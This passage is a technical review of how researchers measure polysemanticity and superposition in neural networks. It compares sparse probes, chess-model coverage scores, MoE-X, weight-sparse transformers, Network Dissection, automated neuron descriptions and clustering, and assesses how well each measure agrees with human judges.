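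A fixed list of concepts therefore favours whichever model's features match the list's level of detail. Broad labels make a large model's neurons look less clean than they are, and narrow labels do the same for a small model's neurons. Researchers could reduce the problem by labelling each concept at two or three levels of detail. Gurnee and colleagues also suggest testing for splitting directly by training a probe to predict a broad neuron's activation from the sum of a few narrower neurons' activations. The seven Pythia models suit this test well because they all use the same tokens.

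Splitting remains a hypothesis for most concepts. Gurnee and colleagues examined individual concepts and found that some gained a dedicated neuron at a certain model size and others seemed to split, but many stayed the same or changed without a clear pattern. They tested only one model of each size, so some of that irregularity could come from the random starting weights.

The number of neurons could also explain the average trend. The largest model has about 43 times as many neurons to search as the smallest, so scores at $k=1$ could rise with size even if the average neuron were no less polysemantic.

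A low score at $k=1$ in a small model is also ambiguous. If F1 rises from 0.6 at $k=1$ to 0.95 at $k=256$, many neurons carry the concept together. If it rises only to 0.65, the layer barely represents the concept, and the low score isn't evidence for or against superposition. A small model may never have learned some facts about people, so researchers need to check F1 across the full range of $k$ before concluding that size made the representation of those facts more concentrated.

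### A sign of superposition in the weights

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for a sign of superposition that they could measure without labelled concepts. For each neuron, they multiplied the length of its vector of input weights by its bias. In all seven models, the early layers stood out for their large input weights and strongly negative biases. They take this as evidence that the first quarter of the feed-forward layers uses substantially more superposition than the rest.

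The reasoning starts from $n$ features that never occur together, such as two-word phrases ending at the same token. Suppose the network stores them in two dimensions, as points spaced evenly around a circle of radius $\alpha$. For each feature, one neuron with bias $b$ reads it back. When feature $i$ is present, the neuron for feature $j$ outputs

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\alpha^2\cos\frac{2\pi(i-j)}{n} + b\right)$$

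This should be 1 for the right neuron and 0 for all the others. The nearest neighbours on the circle are the hardest to silence, so the two conditions are $\alpha^2 + b = 1$ and $\alpha^2\cos(2\pi/n) + b = 0$, which give

$$\alpha^2 = \frac{1}{1-\cos(2\pi/n)}, \qquad b = -\frac{\cos(2\pi/n)}{1-\cos(2\pi/n)}$$

| Features in two dimensions | Length of input weights ($\alpha$) | Bias ($b$) | Product |
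|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 2.3 | −4.2 | −9.7 |
| 100 | 22.5 | −506 | −11,400 |

With five or more features, neighbouring features are less than a right angle apart, so each neuron picks up some of its neighbour's signal. A negative bias cancels that signal, and larger weights bring the correct feature back up to 1. As the features are packed more tightly, the bias becomes more negative and the weights become larger.

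This construction has one neuron for every feature, so it describes crowding in the residual stream that the neurons read from, not on the neurons themselves. Gurnee and colleagues consider it plausible that the two occur together. They also acknowledge that something else could explain the weights, and that features less clear-cut than phrases might share neurons without producing this pattern in the weights.

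The product is also hard to compare across architectures because it depends on the scale of the weights. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias by 10 and dividing its output weights by 10 leaves its behaviour unchanged but makes the product 100 times as large. Layers of the same model may have similar scales, which would make the pattern within Pythia meaningful, but two designs with different activation functions or normalising steps could easily have different scales.

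The pattern does fit what the probes found. Phrases share neurons in early layers, while whole-text properties such as "French" seem to have dedicated neurons in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this is because phrases tolerate interference better. A phrase is either present or absent, so a neuron's activation can differ widely between the two cases, and a little interference does no harm. Recognising French requires adding up many weak clues, which interference could obscure.

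If they are right, a new design could reduce sharing in some layers but not others. Scores based on the best layer for each concept, like Gurnee's and Herbst's, would miss an improvement in early layers if the best neurons are in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues think that attempts to reduce superposition should concentrate on the early layers. They expect that attempts to remove it altogether will either hide it or produce models that can't compete.

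### Activation functions, tested on chess

Nobody appears to have run sparse probes on language models that differ only in whether they use SoLU, GeLU, ReLU or a gated layer. In the SoLU study, people judged neurons by eye. Sparse probes were proposed to replace such judgements, but apparently have not been used to test the study's question. A first test could use the pairs of small models, with one to four layers, that Neel Nanda has already trained. Each pair has one SoLU model and one GeLU model, which started from the same weights and were trained on the same data in the same order. Comparing GeLU with ReLU in this way would require training new models.

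The closest substitute comes from chess. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, trained eight-layer transformers to predict the next character in written records of games. The record determines the position of every piece, so each character comes with exact labels for 768 properties, such as "there is a white knight on f3" (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares). For each property $g$, they searched the sixth layer for the neuron $i$ and threshold $t$ with the highest F1, and averaged the results:

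$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{768}\sum_{g}\,\max_{i,\,t}\,F_1(i,t;g)$$

This is almost a probe with $k=1$, although the definition doesn't set aside separate test data. Their second score, reconstruction, uses every neuron that indicates a property with a precision of at least 0.95 on training data. It predicts that a piece is on a square if any of the neurons for that property fires, and compares the predicted board with the real one on new data.

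| Activation function | Validation loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeLU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| ReLU | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| GEGLU (gated) | 0.209 | 0.255 | 0.394 |
| SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |

GeLU did best on both scores and SoLU did clearly worse, the opposite of what the human judges found in most language models. Yang and colleagues conclude that earlier designs which claimed to improve interpretability don't do well in practice. The table only weakly supports this broad conclusion. Each row seems to come from a single trained model. The ranking of ReLU below GeLU also conflicts with another of their experiments, in which making activations sparser, by using ReLU or keeping only the largest ones, usually raised coverage.

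The measure may also treat the activation functions unequally. It counts a neuron as firing only when its activation exceeds some fraction of its maximum. GEGLU multiplies two numbers that can each be negative, so a gated neuron can signal a property with a strongly negative value. Coverage would miss this, but a logistic regression would give the neuron a negative weight. A gated layer also needs 50% more parameters for the same number of neurons, so the comparison can't have matched both neuron count and parameter count.

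SoLU has a different problem. Its softmax divides by a sum that varies from token to token, so a neuron could receive the same input each time a knight is on f3 and still produce a large activation in one position and a small one in another. This makes a fixed threshold less accurate. LayerNorm cancels that sum, so scoring the neurons both before and after it would show how much of SoLU's poor result comes from the rescaling.

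### Wider layers and sparser experts

To prepare for a new design, Yang and colleagues varied the width of the feed-forward layer in chess models and found that coverage rose with it. Coverage rose faster when they widened only this layer than when they widened the whole model. They attribute this to wide layers having enough neurons to give features their own, and to sparse activations keeping features from interfering with each other. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) had already explored similar properties, but in toy networks that were not transformers and didn't process language.

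A mixture-of-experts layer is already wide and sparse, because one can treat all its experts as a single large layer in which most neurons are at zero. The new design, MoE-X, makes it sparser in two ways. Each expert uses ReLU, which sets many of its activations to exactly zero. The router then prefers the experts in which the fewest neurons would fire. To avoid running every expert, it treats an expert's input weights as draws from normal distributions. The input to each of the expert's $D$ neurons is then also normal, with a mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ that are cheap to compute for the current token, and the expected number of firing neurons is

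$$D\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. With the standard router, about 313 neurons fired per token, and with this one about 166.

Yang and colleagues compared MoE-X with other designs at the same number of active parameters. They multiplied each expert neuron's activation by its expert's router weight, so the neuron counts as zero on tokens not routed to that expert. This scores neurons on all tokens, which Herbst and colleagues did not do in their comparison.

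| Chess model | Validation loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GeLU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |
| Monet, HD version | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, VD version | 0.212 | 0.283 | 0.482 |

The standard mixture-of-experts model still beats the dense one, so restricting each expert to its own tokens isn't the only possible cause of such a gap. But it has 16,384 neurons to search, compared with 4,096 in the dense model. In the experiment on width, a dense model with 8,192 neurons reached a coverage of 0.53. If the training was otherwise the same, doubling the width of the dense layer helped more than routing did.

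MoE-X barely improves on the standard mixture in coverage, and nearly all of its advantage is in reconstruction. Using ReLU in the experts, with the standard router, raised reconstruction from 0.734 to 0.829 while coverage fell slightly, from 0.424 to 0.418. The best neuron for a typical property was therefore no better. The gain seems to come from having more neurons that are precise but incomplete, each firing on only some of the positions with a given piece. A probe with $k=1$ would have shown almost no difference between the two designs.

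Much of the gain in reconstruction also depends on how the researchers trained MoE-X. They started from the weights of a trained dense model, a shortcut called upcycling. When trained from scratch, MoE-X scored 0.398 for coverage and 0.657 for reconstruction. A dense model that continued training scored 0.377 and 0.674. The main reconstruction gap of 0.23 shrinks to 0.05 if both models start from scratch, and to 0.17 if the upcycled model is compared with the dense model that trained for longer.

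They upcycled because each expert trains on only about a quarter of the tokens when two of eight are active, and coverage in a dense model kept rising after the validation loss had levelled off. In other comparisons too, two models can have the same loss but different single-neuron scores because one of them trained for longer.

Yang and colleagues also trained MoE-X on ordinary web text. Its smaller version had a perplexity of 19.4 on a standard test set, compared with 22.8 for a dense GPT-2 model and 18.4 for a standard mixture of experts. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The dense model is smaller, though, using 124 million parameters per token to MoE-X's 180 million. To measure interpretability, they used a language model rather than labelled concepts. It described each of 1,000 randomly chosen neurons, then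 used the description to tell text that activates the neuron from text that doesn't. On this test, the smaller MoE-X matched a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2, and a larger MoE-X did better.

Monet (Park and colleagues, 2024), a "mixture of monosemantic experts", divides its layers into a very large number of small experts and builds something like a sparse autoencoder's dictionary into training. In the chess test, both versions scored below the ordinary dense model, though their loss was no worse. Yang and colleagues suspect this is because Monet builds its experts' router scores from shared parts, which stops the experts from working independently, but they didn't test this explanation. The result also comes from a chess test run by researchers with a competing design, and Monet's experts may be more meaningful as whole units than neuron by neuron.

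### Setting most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) constrained the connections instead of the activations. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually tightening the limit. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many of them.

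They mainly measured the size of a circuit, the part of the network that a task requires. They wrote 20 simple tasks about Python code, such as deciding whether a string should close with a single or a double quote. For each task, they fixed as many neurons and channels as possible at their average activation while keeping the loss on the task below a target. They then counted the nonzero weights, or edges, between those that remained. Among models with the same loss on ordinary code, circuits were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in the dense ones.

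Some circuits are small enough to read in full. The one for closing quotes has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects any quotation mark, a second distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the quote type to the end of the string. Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over all earlier tokens. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted from this that longer lists would dilute the signal and cause the model to make errors.

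Circuit size doesn't measure polysemanticity. In the table $F$ from the beginning, with neurons as rows and features as columns, a small circuit suggests that a feature's column has few large entries. A polysemantic neuron has several large entries in its row, and a circuit for one task can't show what else a neuron does. For example, the quotes circuit uses only 9 of the 41 edges of its main components. When Gao and colleagues checked neurons and channels on ordinary code, some were exactly monosemantic and others weren't.

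The 16-fold reduction also combines the effects of using fewer neurons and having fewer connections between them. If ten channels feed ten neurons, a dense model has 100 edges between them, while a sparse model might have 15 with the same number of neurons. Counting nodes separately would show how much of the reduction comes from concentrating the task on fewer neurons.

Sparser weights make a model of a given size easier to interpret but worse at predicting text. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues haven't managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the best language models.

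Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether single weights can be interpreted. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write short rules for when the weight matters. To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. If the rule is right, this restores most of the performance lost by removing the weight everywhere, while keeping the weight only where the rule doesn't apply restores very little. They counted a weight as robustly interpretable if its rule clearly passed this test, on average, over ten new stretches of text.

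| Model | Nonzero weights with a robust rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 15.0% |
| Drori (2026), sparse | 9.6% |
| Drori (2026), dense | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture and were trained on the same collection of simple stories. Individual weights tend to matter more in the sparse model, which could make them easier to describe, but Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report the same ordering among weights with effects of similar size. The dense model is ahead in absolute numbers because about 98% of the sparse model's weights are zero. 9.6% of its nonzero weights is only about 0.2% of all the positions in its weight matrices, compared with 1.5% in the dense model.

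We can't infer the share of monosemantic neurons from these percentages, because a neuron can respond to several unrelated features even if each of its weights has a simple rule. For example, a neuron that responds to both French and prime numbers might receive each signal through a different weight.

### Giving each expert its own output

In a standard mixture of experts, all the chosen experts add their results to the same output coordinates. Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, gave each expert its own coordinate. Every layer has 768 experts with 8 neurons each, and the router picks 38 experts per token. Each expert reads the whole input but writes a single number, so two experts in the same layer can't overwrite each other.

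They scored output coordinates rather than neurons. A language model described each coordinate using passages where that coordinate had some of its largest values, then tested the description on new passages. A coordinate scores higher when its own description fits its passages better than another coordinate's description does.

| Model | Loss | Specificity of coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.452 | 0.375 |
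| Standard mixture of experts | 2.22 | 0.268 |
| Mixture of wide experts | 2.417 | 0.523 |

The new design's loss is no higher than that of a dense model that does the same amount of computation, but it is 0.2 higher than that of the standard mixture, which used 3.3% more computation. Mankash and colleagues trained two models of each kind to measure loss and scored one of each for specificity.

To match the computation, the dense baseline has only 455 neurons per layer, and they write to 768 coordinates. Those coordinates can't all vary independently, so a description of one is more likely to fit others as well. Dense models usually have about four times as many neurons per layer as coordinates, and one with those proportions might score higher.

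The standard mixture's low score is consistent with the high single-neuron scores that Herbst and colleagues reported. An ordinary layer's output has no special axes, so even perfectly monosemantic neurons could write to it in overlapping directions. Conversely, a readable coordinate in the new design could depend on 8 polysemantic neurons inside its expert.

### Which of these results can be compared?

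The measures differ in what they score and in how they choose it:

| Measure | What it scores | Which ones count |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probe with $k=1$ | Neurons | The best one for each labelled concept |
| Coverage in chess | Neurons | The best one for each board property |
| Descriptions of MoE-X neurons | Neurons | A random sample |
| Specificity | Output coordinates | Coordinates described from their high values |
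| Circuit size | Connections between parts of the network | The smallest set found for each task |
| Rules for single weights | Nonzero weights | A random sample |

Of these measures, only coverage is close to a sparse probe. Both give higher scores to models that have one good neuron per concept, and both tend to give higher scores to models with more neurons. The direction of their results can be compared but the size can't, because a coverage of 0.42 on chess boards and an F1 of 0.95 on parts of speech are for different concepts of different difficulty. The descriptions of MoE-X neurons are more like the SoLU judgements, since both test whether a short description fits a randomly chosen neuron.

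The other three measures could all improve while the share of polysemantic neurons stayed the same. Nobody can convert a 16-fold reduction in circuit size into a coverage score, or rank weight-sparse models against MoE-X using the published numbers.

Running the same probes on these models would make their results comparable. Gao and colleagues have released their sparse models, which they trained on Python, and 20 of the 58 concepts that Herbst and colleagues used are properties of program code. Drori's matched sparse and dense models would allow a test of sparse weights, and Nanda's small models would allow a matched comparison of SoLU and GeLU.

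## Do other automatic measures and human judges agree with probes?

Running the same probes on every model would put architectures on one scale, but probes can only replace people if they rank both neurons and architectures as careful human judges would. Agreement on neurons doesn't guarantee agreement on architectures. For example, a measure might order the neurons within each of two models exactly as people do, but score every neuron in one model 0.1 too high because that model's design scales activations differently. The measure could then rank the two designs wrongly.

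Human judges also disagree with each other, which limits how closely any automatic score can match them. One of the three SoLU judges accepted half as many baseline neurons as the other two. The most direct tests of automatic scores against human judgments come from image models, where automatic comparisons of architectures also began earlier.

### Matching units to labelled image regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared image networks with a method close to a sparse probe at $k=1$. Their dataset labels regions of images with 1,197 concepts, including objects, textures and colours. A unit here is one channel of a layer, which produces an activation at each position in the image. For each unit, they marked the region $M$ where its activation was in its top 0.5% and compared it with the region $L$ labelled with a concept, adding up areas over the whole dataset:

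$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}$$

A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if this ratio exceeded 0.04. A layer's score was the number of different concepts with a detector. The ratio converts to F1 as $2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$, so the threshold corresponds to an F1 of 0.08. This threshold is lenient, but regions are hard to match exactly, and Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds ranked the networks in the same order.

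By this count, ResNet came first, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Language-model comparisons often lack two of the controls used here. Randomly rotating the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer removed 80% of the detected concepts, so the concepts line up with units. Retraining AlexNet from different random weights gave similar counts. But tripling the width of that layer produced many more detected concepts, so the ranking may partly reflect how many units each network has.

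Bau and colleagues also asked people whether a label described most of the 15 image patches that activated a unit most strongly. The table gives the share of labels that people accepted in each layer of one AlexNet.

| Layer | Labels written by people | Labels from Network Dissection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 91% | 71% |

These figures cover only units that people had already found interpretable, such as 194 of the 256 in layer 5. They can't show whether the method also gives high scores to units that make no sense to people. They also don't test the ranking of architectures, because they come from a single network. The method shares a weakness with sparse probes, since a unit scores badly if it detects something the dataset doesn't label.

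### Predicting which image activates a unit

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine image models using only human judgements. A participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. The unit's score was the share of correct choices, and guessing would give 0.5 on average. About 30 people judged each of 767 units, drawn at random from many layers.

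People were right about 80% of the time for every model, and most differences between models weren't statistically significant. No newer model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, including the ResNets. This doesn't necessarily contradict Network Dissection, because the two studies used different versions of ResNet and measured different things. Network Dissection counted concepts with at least one detector in the last convolutional layer, while the human experiment averaged over random units. A network could have detectors for more concepts without its typical unit being easier to interpret. Similarly, Herbst and colleagues reported best-neuron scores, while the SoLU study used a random sample.

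The human scores also depended heavily on which images people judged. At first, the two new images were among the most and least activating in the whole dataset. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme images for two of the models, accuracy dropped sharply, and the units that were easiest with the extreme images weren't reliably the easiest with the less extreme ones. They also found no meaningful relation between how sparsely a unit activates and how well people predict its response. This is discouraging for designs that rely on sparse activations to make neurons easier to interpret, although language models may differ.

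Even a perfect score on this task wouldn't show that a unit has one meaning. Suppose a unit responds to dogs and cars, and its nine example images show five dogs and four cars. Someone who then has to choose between a car and a cloud will correctly pick the car. The task tests whether people can predict what activates a unit, and they can do this for a polysemantic unit if the examples cover all its meanings.

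Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore replaced the participants with a model that rates how similar two images look. For each new image, they calculate its average similarity to the strongly activating examples minus its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. If this difference is $\Delta_+$ for the image that really activates the unit more and $\Delta_-$ for the other, the estimated chance of a correct choice is

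$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(\alpha\,(\Delta_+ - \Delta_-)\big)$$

They set the constant $\alpha$ using 5% of the units with human scores, and average $p$ over 20 pairs of images to get the Machine Interpretability Score.

| Comparison with human scores | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Averages over a model's units | 0.98 |
| Single units from the 2023 experiment | 0.80 |
| Single units in a new experiment | 0.85 |

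The correlation of 0.80 is close to the maximum. Human scores based on only 30 answers per unit are so noisy that even a perfect measure would reach about 0.82. For the new experiment, the researchers picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring untested units in each of two networks before collecting any answers. The 236 participants did better on the high-scoring units than on random ones, and worse on the low-scoring units. This is good evidence that the score predicts human performance, although picking extreme units tends to raise the correlation.

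The 0.98 correlation is less convincing as evidence about architectures. The human data cover 14 conditions rather than nine because two models were also tested in other settings, apparently harder versions of the task. A score that reflected only task difficulty, and not differences between architectures, would still correlate with the human results across those conditions.

Without human judges, the researchers could score more than 70 million units in 835 models. Average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest, and more accurate classifiers tended to score lower. Wider layers tended to score higher, which agrees with Network Dissection's result for AlexNet, though width may be confounded with other properties such as depth. In a ResNet trained for 100 passes through its data, the score peaked at about 0.93 after the first pass and then fell. Training length therefore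 affects this score, as it affected coverage in the chess models.

### Describing a neuron and testing the description

For language models, the most common automatic measure has a model describe a neuron in words. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) introduced the method, using GPT-4 to explain GPT-2 neurons. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. One model reads passages on which the neuron fires and writes a short description. A second model reads only the description and predicts how strongly the neuron fires on each token of other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

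Unlike a sparse probe for a fixed list of concepts, the method starts from the neuron. It can therefore find meanings that nobody has labelled, and applying it to a random sample of neurons could show how common describable neurons are in a model.

Predicting every activation is expensive, so Paulo and colleagues tested cheaper tasks. In detection, the second model predicts whether a whole passage activates the unit. In fuzzing, it is given passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether those tokens activate the unit. Each task costs about $600 to $700 per 100,000 units with an open model, compared with $3,600 to $18,700 for the original method, so using detection to score descriptions for every neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model would cost around $3,000.

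Paulo and colleagues had human raters judge descriptions of 81 sparse autoencoder latents on 700 passages, using a four-point scale from "not related" to a full description of what activates the latent. They then compared the raters' ranking of the latents with the ranking from each automatic score.

| Automatic score | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Predicting activations | 0.60 |
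| Detection | 0.59 |
| Whether the description makes the passage easier to predict | 0.34 |
| Similarity between description and passage in an embedding model | 0.32 |

With 81 latents, the 95% interval around 0.69 runs from roughly 0.55 to 0.79, and the one around 0.59 from 0.43 to 0.72, so it's unclear which of the top three is best. The raters also judged how well a given description fitted a latent, not how many meanings it had, and they didn't rate any ordinary neurons.

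These scores can be high even for a neuron that responds to unrelated things, because a description can contain several meanings. For example, a neuron that fires on French and on "prime factors" could get an excellent score from the description "French text, or the phrase 'prime factors'". *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the purpose of the scores as checking whether features respond to "coherent, singular concepts". To use them as evidence about polysemanticity, researchers would also have to count the unrelated parts of each description.

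A neuron can also score badly despite having one clear function. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6. They suggest describing such latents by their effect on the output instead. Among the latents they tested, those with low fuzzing scores tended to be slightly easier to describe this way.

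The score depends on which activations the describing model is given, as it did with human judges. Descriptions based on the strongest activations were precise but failed to predict many of the weaker ones. Descriptions based on samples from the whole range predicted these better but were sometimes too broad to be useful. The choice of activations could therefore raise or lower the ranking of an architecture such as SoLU, which changes the relation between strong and weak activations.

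The scoring procedure can also affect the result. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) argues that choices in the procedure account for most of the variance in such scores. Methods with the same name can also differ. For activation prediction, that study asks for one number per passage, while *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) asks about every token. The latter study concerns structural shortcuts in the test data, which could let a scorer succeed without using the description. For instance, if correctly marked passages usually had their marks near the middle and incorrect ones didn't, a scorer could choose correctly from the position alone. Researchers should therefore run the same procedure with descriptions shuffled between neurons and subtract that score before comparing architectures.

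### Clustering the texts that activate a neuron

Clustering more directly estimates how many meanings a neuron has. Researchers collect texts that make the neuron fire and check whether the texts fall into separate groups. Gurnee and colleagues describe a basic version that clusters the layer's input vectors, and they treat a single clear group as evidence that the neuron has one meaning.

Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, first filters those vectors through the neuron's own input weights. If $h$ is the vector that the layer receives and $w$ holds the neuron's weights, the neuron embedding is their product entry by entry:

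$$e = h \odot w$$

Adding up the entries of $e$, plus the bias, gives the neuron's input, so $e$ records which parts of the vector made the neuron fire. Take a neuron with weights (2, 2, 0) and two texts:

| Text | Vector $h$ | Embedding $e$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 5) | (2, 0, 0) | 2 |
| B | (0, 1, 5) | (0, 2, 0) | 2 |

The neuron fires equally on both. A large third entry that doesn't affect the neuron makes the original vectors look almost identical, with a distance of 0.04 (one minus the cosine of the angle between them). The embeddings have a distance of 1, which correctly shows that the neuron fires for two different reasons.

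In GPT-2, Foote found that these embeddings formed tighter and better separated groups than the original vectors. For one neuron, examples of the main meaning outnumbered examples of a second meaning almost 50 to 1, so a person reading 20 snippets would probably miss the second. Foote proposes several measures of polysemanticity, including the number of groups and the average and largest distances between examples, but these can give conflicting results. If 98 examples have one meaning and 2 have another, and the distance is 1 between examples with different meanings and 0 between examples with the same meaning, the largest distance is 1 but the average over all pairs is only 0.04.

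The number of groups also depends on the distance at which the method merges them, and it doesn't show whether the groups are related. In one of Foote's neurons, two of the six groups concern numbers of events. The analysis also leaves out the weak activations where SoLU's extra meanings seemed to be, because it used only examples that activated the neuron to at least 75% of its maximum.

Comparing architectures this way has a more basic problem. The embedding depends on the axes of the vector $h$, but $h$ comes from the residual stream, which has no special axes. If we rotate the first two axes of the example by 45 degrees, the neuron's weights become (2.83, 0, 0), both texts have the embedding (2, 0, 0), and the distance between them drops from 1 to 0. The neuron behaves exactly as before but now seems to have one meaning. The groups that Foote found in GPT-2 may still be real, but a difference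 in average distance between two architectures could come from how each happens to use its axes.

Foote reports no comparison with human ratings. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes user studies designed to compare automatic scores for clarity and polysemanticity with people's perception. *NeuronScope* (2026) illustrates its clustering method with a single neuron in a Llama model. This example shows that clustering can separate meanings, but not how often it would agree with a human judge.

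### Estimating how many features a layer represents

Neither probes nor clustering measures superposition itself, which concerns the number of features in a whole layer. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate that number with a sparse autoencoder. They add up how strongly each latent is active over many samples and divide by the total for all latents, which gives each latent a share $p_i$. The effective number of features $F$ comes from the entropy of these shares, and dividing it by the number of dimensions $N$ gives the measure of superposition:

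$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}, \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}$$

Four latents with equal shares count as 4 features. If one has a share of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, they count as about 2.6 features. A value of $\psi$ above 1 indicates superposition.

No human judge could check such a number by reading text, so Bereska and colleagues used toy models whose weights reveal how features share dimensions. Across 100 models that represented 20 features in 5 dimensions, the autoencoder estimates correlated at 0.94 with reference values calculated from the weights. In another test, the estimate levelled off as the autoencoder grew if the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but kept rising if the penalty was weak, because the autoencoder split features into smaller pieces. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing networks only when the autoencoders have the same settings, and not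 treating $F$ as a literal count.

Earlier work had found that dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, makes neurons more polysemantic because the network spreads each feature over several neurons as a backup. But in an experiment by Bereska and colleagues, dropout reduced the effective number of features by up to half. They suggest that the backup copies use up space, so the network represents fewer features. If so, a design could reduce superposition while making more of its neurons polysemantic. A layer-level measure and a single-neuron measure could then rank two designs in opposite orders without either being wrong.

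The measure gives rare features little weight, although theory predicts that they are the most likely to share dimensions. Suppose 100 common features account for 90% of all activation and 1,000 rare ones for the other 10%, split equally within each group. The effective number of features is about 174. With 10,000 rare features instead, it rises only to about 219.

In the smallest Pythia model, Bereska and colleagues found the most features in an early feed-forward layer, labelled MLP 1. This is consistent with the sign of superposition that Gurnee and colleagues found in the weights of early layers. If the layers are numbered from zero, MLP 1 is also the layer with the polysemantic neurons for "prime factors" and "social security". The size of the effect is less clear. Bereska and colleagues report 10,000 effective features in one place and 5,600 in another, and describe the first figure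 as 20 times the number of neurons. That ratio matches the 512 numbers in the layer's output. Counting the layer's 2,048 entries after the nonlinearity as its neurons would make the ratio about 5, or 3 with the lower feature count. In a mixture-of-experts model, researchers would also have to decide whether $N$ includes all the experts or only the active ones.

### How the measures compare with each other and with people

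| Measure | Starting point | Human labels needed | What a high score means | Known failure | Checked against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probe, $k=1$ | Concept | For every concept | One neuron separates the concept from the negatives | Misses the neuron's other meanings | No ratings of the same neurons in the architecture comparisons |
| Network Dissection | Unit and list of concepts | For image regions | Many concepts have a matching unit | Misses unlabelled concepts | Labels for one network |
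| Machine Interpretability Score | Unit | None | Similar images activate the unit | Can accept several meanings | Yes, on units and models |
| Description scoring | Neuron or latent | None | A description predicts the activations | Can accept several meanings | Yes, on 81 latents |
| Distance between neuron embeddings | Neuron | None | The neuron fires for different reasons | Depends on the choice of axes | None reported |
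| Effective features per dimension | Layer | None | More superposition | Depends on the autoencoder, gives rare features little weight | No, only against toy models |

The measures assess different things, so they can give different results even when each works as intended. In the personalisation study, for example, Mixtral compared well with a dense model on one measure but not on the other.

The most relevant evidence for sparse probes would be a comparison of probe scores with independent judges' ratings of the same neurons, but neither Gurnee and colleagues nor Herbst and colleagues report one. Gurnee and colleagues did examine many individual neurons closely. The closest substitute is Network Dissection, which also matches single units to labelled concepts, and people accepted between 37% and 71% of its labels. The Machine Interpretability Score agrees strongly with human judgments,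 but it imitates the task that people performed and a sparse probe does not, so that result doesn't carry over to sparse probes.

A direct test would take less than seven hours of rating time in total. Two judges could each rate the same 100 randomly chosen neurons, spending two minutes on each and reading samples from the whole range of activations. The automatic score for each neuron would be its best F1 over a large library of concepts, measured on ordinary text. If the true correlation between ratings and scores were 0.7, 100 neurons would be enough to estimate it to within about 0.1. The agreement between the two judges would indicate how high the measured correlation could be. The 660 neurons from the SoLU study already have ratings, so probing them would allow a first comparison without any new rating, although those judges saw only strong activations.
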